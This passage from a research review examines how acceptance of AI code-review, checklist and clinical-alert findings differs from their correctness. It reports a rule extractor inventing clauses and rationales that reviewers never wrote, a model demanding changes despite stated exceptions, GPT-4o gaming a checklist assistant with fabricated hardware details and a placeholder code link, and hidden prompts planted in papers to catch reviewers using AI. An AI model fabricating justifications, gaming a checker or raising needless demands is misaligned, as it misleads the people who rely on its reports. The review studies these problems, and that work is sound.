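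The average time to complete a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes before the checker was introduced to 8 hours 20 minutes afterwards. It rose by more than half in two of the three projects but fell by about half in the third. Reviews could have taken longer because authors were fixing more faults, checking comments carefully or wasting time on false alarms.

In the project with faster reviews, human reviewers' comments also fell, from 0.37 per pull request to 0.08. The checker may have caught the problems that reviewers used to catch, or reviewers may have stopped looking because they assumed the checker would catch them. One Beko employee raised the second possibility as a worry in a survey, and it would mean that reviewers were making errors of omission. The number of comments isn't enough to tell which happened, and Beko didn't introduce the checker at random, so something else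 may also have changed.

Kleene, a checker at the Japanese company GA technologies, is closer to the design in which a user finishes work and then has it checked. Developers run it on their own changes before any colleague sees them. A language model extracts rules from human reviewers' past comments, and later findings cite the rule they are based on. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) tracked these rules over 65 days from July to September 2026 in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*.

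Kleene produced 1,799 findings that named an identifiable rule, but it withheld about half of them, nearly always because the reviewing model classified them as not worth reporting. Of the 885 that remained, 190 (21%) led to a recorded code change. Some of these changes don't show that anyone agreed with the finding, because Kleene has an automatic mode that makes repairs.

The researchers also compared 12 of the rules with the human comments behind them. Kleene's findings had cited 56 separate clauses of these rules as reasons. Human reviewers had stated only 2 of the clauses outright. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and the remaining 16 had no source that the researchers could find. For example, a reviewer had asked for a maximum and a minimum on a list of IDs. The extracted rule added an argument about the cost of processing each item, and a later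 finding relied on that argument. An author who looked up the rule would find that it existed, and might wrongly assume that a colleague had written the reasoning. (The 12 rules weren't a random sample, so these counts may not be typical.)

In a separate test, the researchers gave a language model rules that included exceptions. In two of the five cases where an exception applied, the model still wrongly required a change. Writing "except emergency accounts" into a guideline may therefore not be enough to prevent false alarms about those accounts.

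### How the choice of measure changes the rate

Other studies of AI comments on GitHub report much lower acceptance than Cynthia and colleagues did. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to comments by the checker CodeRabbit. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to and rejected 56.3%, and the rest started a discussion. But only 31,073 of the 332,693 comments received a reply. Developers who disagree with a comment may be more likely to reply and explain why, since those who agree may just fix the code.

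Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter test. They counted a ready-made fix as adopted only if the merged code had moved closer to it and nobody had reversed the change before the merge. By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of fixes from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. They also read a sample of discussions about fixes that developers hadn't adopted. In 11.2% of these, someone had said the problem was fixed, but the researchers found no matching change. However, 24.0% of the developers had solved the problem in a different way, which this measure doesn't count as adoption.

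| System | What counts as acceptance | Out of which comments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCommenter | A code change that fixes the issue (estimate) | All posted comments | 40% |
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | All comments | 55–73% |
| Beko's checker | The author chooses the label "Resolved" | Labelled comments on merged changes | 74% |
| CodeRabbit | The reply shows that the developer accepted the comment | Comments with a reply | 36% |
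| AI agents in 300 projects | The merged code is closer to the proposed fix | Comments with a ready-made fix | 17% |
| Kleene | The log records a code change | Rule-based findings not withheld | 21% |

The systems, users and years also differ, so differences in measurement don't explain all of the variation. But a rate based on clicks is hardly comparable with one based on surviving code.

The reasons for rejection also depend on the sample. False alarms were the most common reason for rejecting CodeRabbit's comments (43% of rejections), ahead of intentional design trade-offs (24%). Cynthia and colleagues found the opposite order. Between September 2023 and September 2025, CodeRabbit's acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month. The share of rejections due to invalid suggestions fell, while the share due to intentional trade-offs grew. Better models seem to make fewer plain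 mistakes but still lack the code author's reasons for design choices.

### Prescribing alerts and sound overrides

Hospitals have kept this kind of record for much longer. When a clinician goes ahead with a prescription despite an alert, the system logs an *override*. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, clinicians override up to 90% of alerts about possible drug interactions. One cause is *alert fatigue*, in which people who see too many unimportant alerts start to dismiss all alerts.

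A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless, because some alerts should be dismissed. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists judged most alerts correct in content but many irrelevant to the patient. Some alerts also appear at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompted hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medicines before the pharmacists had finished their part of the process. Dismissing such an alert is correct, but the log still records the dismissal as an override.

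Patients' histories can help identify which overrides are justified. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* used records of earlier doses to find allergy alerts that were probably false. If a patient has already taken the same drug without a reaction, the clinician has good reason to override the alert.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts warning that a patient's genes could slow the breakdown of a common painkiller. Clinicians overrode 37% of them between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% otherwise. Past tolerance may have been a sound reason to go ahead, or clinicians may have repeated an old prescription out of habit. They also overrode a smaller share of alerts for patients with the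 stronger genetic effect (30%) than for those with the weaker one (39%), which suggests that at least some clinicians were weighing the risk. Override rates ranged from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology, but we can't tell from these rates alone which specialty was closer to being right.

The way a system presents an alert can matter a great deal too. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, its warnings 54.2% and its reminders 1.0%. More serious problems tend to get stronger alerts, so the difference isn't due to presentation alone. But after the hospital downgraded some kinds of alert to reminders, including those about drugs prescribed for the wrong condition, more of those prescriptions went through. Mandatory alerts would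 presumably also stop nearly all the prescriptions they flagged by mistake.

### Why acceptance is not correctness

If *s* is the share of findings that are right, the two acceptance rates from the example of the twenty settings combine as follows:

overall acceptance = *s* × (share of right findings accepted) + (1 − *s*) × (share of wrong findings accepted)

Suppose that 80% of Copilot's comments were right, which is an invented figure, and that developers really did accept every comment they resolved. The overall rate of 72.9% would then fit any of these cases:

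| Wrong comments accepted | Right comments accepted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 100% | 66% |

The log would look the same whether developers caught every false alarm, as in the first row, or accepted all the false alarms and rejected a third of the good advice, as in the last row.

A review comment may be marked resolved when the fault it correctly identified is still present. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should accept only positive quantities but accepts −3. Reformatting the line can make the comment look outdated without fixing anything. A first repair might reject negative numbers but still accept zero, and a later change elsewhere in the program could bring the fault back after a full repair. Alenezi built artificial code histories containing such cases. A program that treated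 any change to the commented line as a repair, and never checked again, wrongly classed the fault as fixed in 460 of the 631 cases where it was still present. Rerunning three tests whenever relevant code changed reduced the error rate to 11%. The histories deliberately included many difficult cases, so the figures don't show how common such mistakes are in practice.

A checker's developers can make the problem worse by treating acceptance as their goal. According to Asada and colleagues, the developers of another code checker, BitsAI-CR, measure how often people act on each rule's comments, which helps them retire accurate rules that people ignore. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict which comments developers will reject, so that a checker could withhold them. Both methods should reduce alert fatigue. But in this data, correct findings that users wrongly reject look the same as false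 alarms, and wrong findings that they accept look like successes. Over time, the checker could get better at producing findings that users accept, whether or not those findings are correct.

### Data that would reveal over-reliance

The most useful addition would be an independent judgement of whether each finding was right. Experts could assess a random sample of findings, including those users accepted without comment, without knowing what the users decided. Google's raters came close, but they saw only comments that had already received feedback, and they judged usefulness as well as correctness.

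A company would also need to know what users would have done without the finding. It could run the checker on everyone's work but temporarily hide a small random share of the findings. Suppose users change 5% of sound settings when a false alarm about them is hidden, and 40% when they see it. Showing the false alarms would then raise the rate of these errors of commission by 35 percentage points. This method would suit only minor findings, because hiding serious security findings would be reckless.

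Measuring errors of omission, the faults users miss because the checker didn't flag them, requires a comparison group working without the checker, as in the controlled trials. Google's randomised release had such a group, but the team mainly measured time and the number of review rounds, not the faults left in each group's code. A company could test explanations in a similar release by randomly varying the ones users see.

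A checker's known mistakes offer an easier way to test for over-reliance. When Google discovered the outdated Python rule, it had a set of comments it knew were wrong. It could have counted how many programmers had followed them, and checked whether those who had opened the link were less likely to do so. This would have measured over-reliance in real work, though the comparison would not have been randomised, and careful people may be more likely to open links.

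Records about configurations may be harder to interpret than records about code. *Active Assist change risk recommenders* (Melnyk and Wang, 2023) announces a Google tool that warns administrators before they delete an important cloud project or remove permissions in active use, and explains what could break. It gives no figures on how often people heed the warnings. Ignoring a correct warning may lead to an outage or a hurried attempt to restore the project, and both would appear in the logs. Wrongly accepting a finding often leaves no such trace. For example, an administrator who puts the break-glass account under the MFA policy will see a clean report, and nothing will seem wrong until someone tests the account or needs it in an emergency.

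## What users say about checkers and their explanations

Logs rarely record why someone accepted or rejected a finding, so researchers also ask users directly. Surveys and interviews can uncover users' reasons and worries, but they measure over-reliance poorly because users can only report the mistakes they notice. Someone who follows a false alarm usually believes it was right, and may report it as useful advice. Someone who leaves in a fault that the checker missed doesn't know it is there, so they can't report it.

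### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

The most relevant reports come from people who ran a checker on their own work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to submit a 15-question checklist with each paper, covering points such as whether the paper discusses its limitations. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker that volunteers could try before submitting their papers to the 2024 conference.

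The assistant sent GPT-4 each question separately, along with the official guidelines for answering it, the author's answer and justification, and the text of the paper. GPT-4 checked the answer for discrepancies with the paper, suggested improvements and gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Goldberg and colleagues worried that the scores would be too harsh, so they showed 0 and 0.5 as the same orange label, "needs improvement". A score of 1 appeared in green.

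Authors made 234 submissions covering 184 papers. Every submission received an orange label on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half received 12 or 13. Because most answers had this label, it could do little to separate faulty answers from sound ones, so authors had to rely on the written explanations. These typically contained four to six points per question. Some were specific, but the most common type of comment on each question was generic. In one example, the model's feedback confirmed an author's answer that a paper contained no theory, but also included advice to clarify the assumptions behind its statistics.

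The researchers received 539 responses to a compulsory survey before use and 78 responses, from 63 people, to an optional survey afterwards. Of those 63 people, 70% found the assistant useful and 70% planned to make changes because of it. An abstract for the Peer Review Congress, which gives slightly different counts, reports that 59 of 65 authors expected the assistant to be useful and 46 still thought so after using it.

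The survey also asked whether the feedback was accurate. Goldberg and colleagues report a statistically significant majority for the other three statements (usefulness, planned changes and future use) but not for accuracy.

In 52 of the later responses, authors described problems, most often inaccuracy (20) and excessive strictness (14). The model's feedback often called for something that was already in the paper. The model also treated a thought experiment as a real one, and took a discussion of "interpretability" to mean that the research involved human subjects. None of the nine complaint categories was specifically about missed faults, but authors would seldom have known about those.

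### Changing the paper or only the description

The most common change authors said they planned was improving the justifications in the checklist (14 people). Only six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing to the paper.

Repeated submissions show a similar pattern. Authors submitted 40 papers twice. They changed at least one answer in 22 of these and at least one justification in 39. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. The model's verdicts changed as follows:

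| What the author changed on a question | Verdict improved | Verdict got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the answer nor the justification | 7% | 12% |
| The justification | 13% | 5% |
| The answer | 15% | 2% |

The verdict stayed the same for about four in five of the rewritten justifications. It changed for 19% of the questions that authors left alone, either because they had edited the paper or because the model was inconsistent.

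A longer justification might direct readers to the right page, which would be a real improvement. It might also be an author's response to a false alarm about something already in the paper, which would be a fairly harmless error of commission.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether someone could get higher scores from the assistant by changing only the justifications. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the assistant's feedback and had it rewrite the justifications. It had three attempts, the same number as real users, and kept the version with the highest score for each question. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications described hardware that the paper didn't mention or gave a placeholder web address for the code, and the assistant still gave them full marks.

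This is a problem for any checker that reads the user's description of the work. The assistant was meant to compare the description with the paper, but it accepted some claims that the paper didn't support. Liu and Gao's models had a similar weakness when they received false assurances about code. In a security configuration, a note that an account is for emergencies could lead a checker to rightly dismiss a false alarm about the break-glass account. The same note could also lead it to dismiss a correct finding about an ordinary account, even without any dishonesty, because the note may be out of date.

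A safer checker would compare the note with evidence the user didn't write. If the sign-in history shows that somebody uses the "emergency" account every morning, the note is wrong. Asking administrators what an exemption is for may still help them think, but their answer shouldn't be enough to close the finding.

### Helpful reports with doubtful findings

Google has since offered authors a more capable tool. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports on its use before submission to two 2026 conferences, STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). The tool looks for errors in proofs and experiments rather than departures from a checklist, but like a checklist tool, it reviews work the user has already written.

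| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| The feedback was mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| It found a theoretical problem that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

If the same people answered the first two questions, at least 37% of the STOC group found the feedback helpful but did not consider it mostly grounded (92.7 + 44.2 − 100). For ICML, the figure is at least 26%.

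These authors may have been consistent, since finding one real error in a proof can be worth reading through a dozen false alarms. One STOC author credited the tool with finding a "fatal bug" in an algorithm. But a helpfulness rating then measures something like the net benefit. It can't show how many false alarms authors followed, and those who called the feedback ungrounded had at least noticed a problem with it.

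### Developers who worry about their own reviews

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked about over-reliance more directly in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed 2,590 responses to a survey from July and August 2026. The questions about AI mostly concerned using it to review other people's code, so the answers are indirect evidence about checking one's own configuration.

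Among developers who had used AI for review, 46% worried at least "about half the time" that, after relying on AI, their own review was insufficient. Yet 78% said AI improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% said it made them worse. Both could be true if AI finds additional problems while the reviewer examines less of the code. In the trial by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI review did comment on fewer lines.

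Worry is a poor measure of how shallow a review is, because careful people may worry more and someone who trusts the AI completely has no reason to worry.

About a quarter of developers (26%) had told the AI to adjust the length, tone or format of its comments, or had seen others do so, and 10% had set up their own display. One, who found reading 15 comments at once intolerable, had them appear one at a time. Developers made these changes to reduce mental effort and avoid annoying the code's authors. The study didn't test whether showing one comment at a time makes each easier to check or easier to click through.

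Developers didn't rank changes to the comments highly. In a statistical model of their rankings, adjusting the comments had a 1% chance of being the most helpful strategy, compared with 20% for running several AI passes or agents. Newman and colleagues found a helpful strategy for each of the most severe problems with AI review except over-reliance.

One popular strategy was to have AI review a change before any human reviewer saw it, and 69% had done this or seen others do it. If code authors run this check themselves, the findings go to the people who know what the code is for. But authors can still act on wrong advice, which is an error of commission. One interviewee described AI comments that made superficial sense but were wrong, and said that people "go ahead and change the code" and introduce problems. People can sometimes notice over-reliance in a colleague who doesn't see it, so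 it may be more useful to ask them about their colleagues' mistakes than about their own.

### Advice that arrives before the user has looked

Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, studied when developers want advice. They interviewed seven employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar, then asked ten developers to review two real code changes each. For one change, an AI review appeared at the start, and for the other, the AI responded only when asked. Four of the ten developers belonged to the team that owned the code.

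Developers generally preferred to see the AI review immediately, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask for help only when they wanted it if they knew the code well. Wanting an immediate review of unfamiliar code is understandable, because that is where an overview helps most, but it is risky because developers who don't know the code are the least able to tell when the overview is wrong.

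One developer worried about getting "a bit colored by" the AI's suggestions and missing something else. The same person liked the immediate breakdown for large changes and proposed a compromise. The AI would first summarise the code, then the developer would look for problems, and then the AI would point out any others. Another developer warned that too many false alarms would cause alert fatigue. The study recorded opinions and behaviour during the reviews, but didn't measure whether anyone missed more faults when the AI's suggestions came first.

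Clinicians raised a similar worry in *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services* (Clausen, Pant and colleagues, 2026). Between 2021 and 2023, 68 Norwegian psychologists and psychiatrists tried a fixed-rule prototype on fictional patients. It automatically displayed a guideline for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and led them through its criteria as a series of yes-or-no choices. The prototype supported clinicians during the assessment rather than checking a finished one.

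The researchers analysed what 20 of the clinicians said aloud while using the system. One said it was easy to be biased with the ADHD guideline visible on the screen. Because the guideline appeared automatically, clinicians also felt obliged to use it when they didn't consider it relevant. They suggested choosing the guideline themselves, and having the system propose one only after they had begun their own assessment.

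Of the 66 clinicians who completed a questionnaire on the display, 54 (82%) agreed that a summary of why the criteria were or weren't met would be helpful. These clinicians apparently objected more to the timing of the guidance than to the guidance itself.

Their suggestion is close to critiquing, but users' preferences don't show which order leads to better decisions. In the house-price experiment by Tian and colleagues, most users of the critical-thinking system would have preferred recommendations, even though recommendations came with more over-reliance.

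### Who answers, and how well they can judge

People who answer these surveys may differ from those who don't. About 9% of the developers Newman and colleagues contacted gave usable responses, and a third of the invited clinicians took part. Google received 857 responses, compared with more than 4,700 reviewed submissions. Another limitation is that Google was surveying users of its own tool.

Goldberg and colleagues checked whether authors who answered the second survey differed from those who didn't by comparing what they had expected before using the assistant. The two groups had expected about the same. This suggests that initial enthusiasm didn't affect who answered, but people who had a bad experience might still have left without answering. About 44 of the 63 who answered found the assistant useful. If a different person submitted each of the 184 papers, the share among all 184 could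 be anywhere from 24%, if none of the others found it useful, to 90%, if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely.

The choice of participants can reverse a result. Newman and colleagues interviewed mostly developers with heavy reviewing loads, who said that authors using AI were more likely to leave review comments unaddressed. In the survey, which went to a random sample, 31% said this had become less common and 24% said it had become more common.

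A survey measures only what people believe about their work, even if its sample is perfectly representative. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared such beliefs with the results of a randomised experiment at ICML 2026. The organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited use. This is indirect evidence about checkers, because the experiment concerned general-purpose language models used to review other people's papers.

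In a survey afterwards, 76.2% of reviewers who had used a language model said it had improved their reviews, and 83.7% said they had verified its output very or extremely carefully. The experiment found little difference in review quality. The conference's area chairs, who oversee reviewers, rated reviews on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. When reviewers from both groups assessed the same paper, reviews by those allowed to use a model scored 0.007 points lower on average (95% confidence interval −0.112 to 0.097). In a separate comparison between papers, reviews written under the policy that allowed models scored 0.08 points higher, but adjusting for their greater length halved that difference.

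This doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong. The experiment compared policies rather than actual use, and some reviewers ignored the ban. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model, as did 22.5% of those under the ban. If those rates also held in the experiment, the policy changed use for about 69% of reviewers. The top of the confidence interval would then correspond to an improvement of about 0.097 / 0.69 = 0.14 points for each of them. Many people could have noticed a real improvement of that size. The 76.2% measures only how common the feeling of improvement was.

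### What only users can report

Surveys can reach people who never use a tool and so don't appear in its logs. One area chair told Kim and colleagues that verifying a model's work seemed to take about as long as doing the job without it. The theory of verification costs involves the same comparison, but here the person avoids the tool instead of accepting its output unchecked.

Anonymous surveys can also uncover hidden use. The conference hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who gave the papers to a language model. These flagged about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the 22.5% of reviewers who admitted using a model, though the first figure counts reviews and the second counts people. Administrators may similarly paste their settings into a chatbot that their organisation doesn't monitor. The official checker's log would then show a setting changing for no apparent reason.

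Interviews can also reveal who feels responsible for checking a finding. One developer told Newman and colleagues that if they ran an AI review on a colleague's code, they would be responsible for verifying everything it produced, but if a bot posted the comments, someone else would be. A log that records only whether people resolved a comment can't show that each expected someone else to check it.
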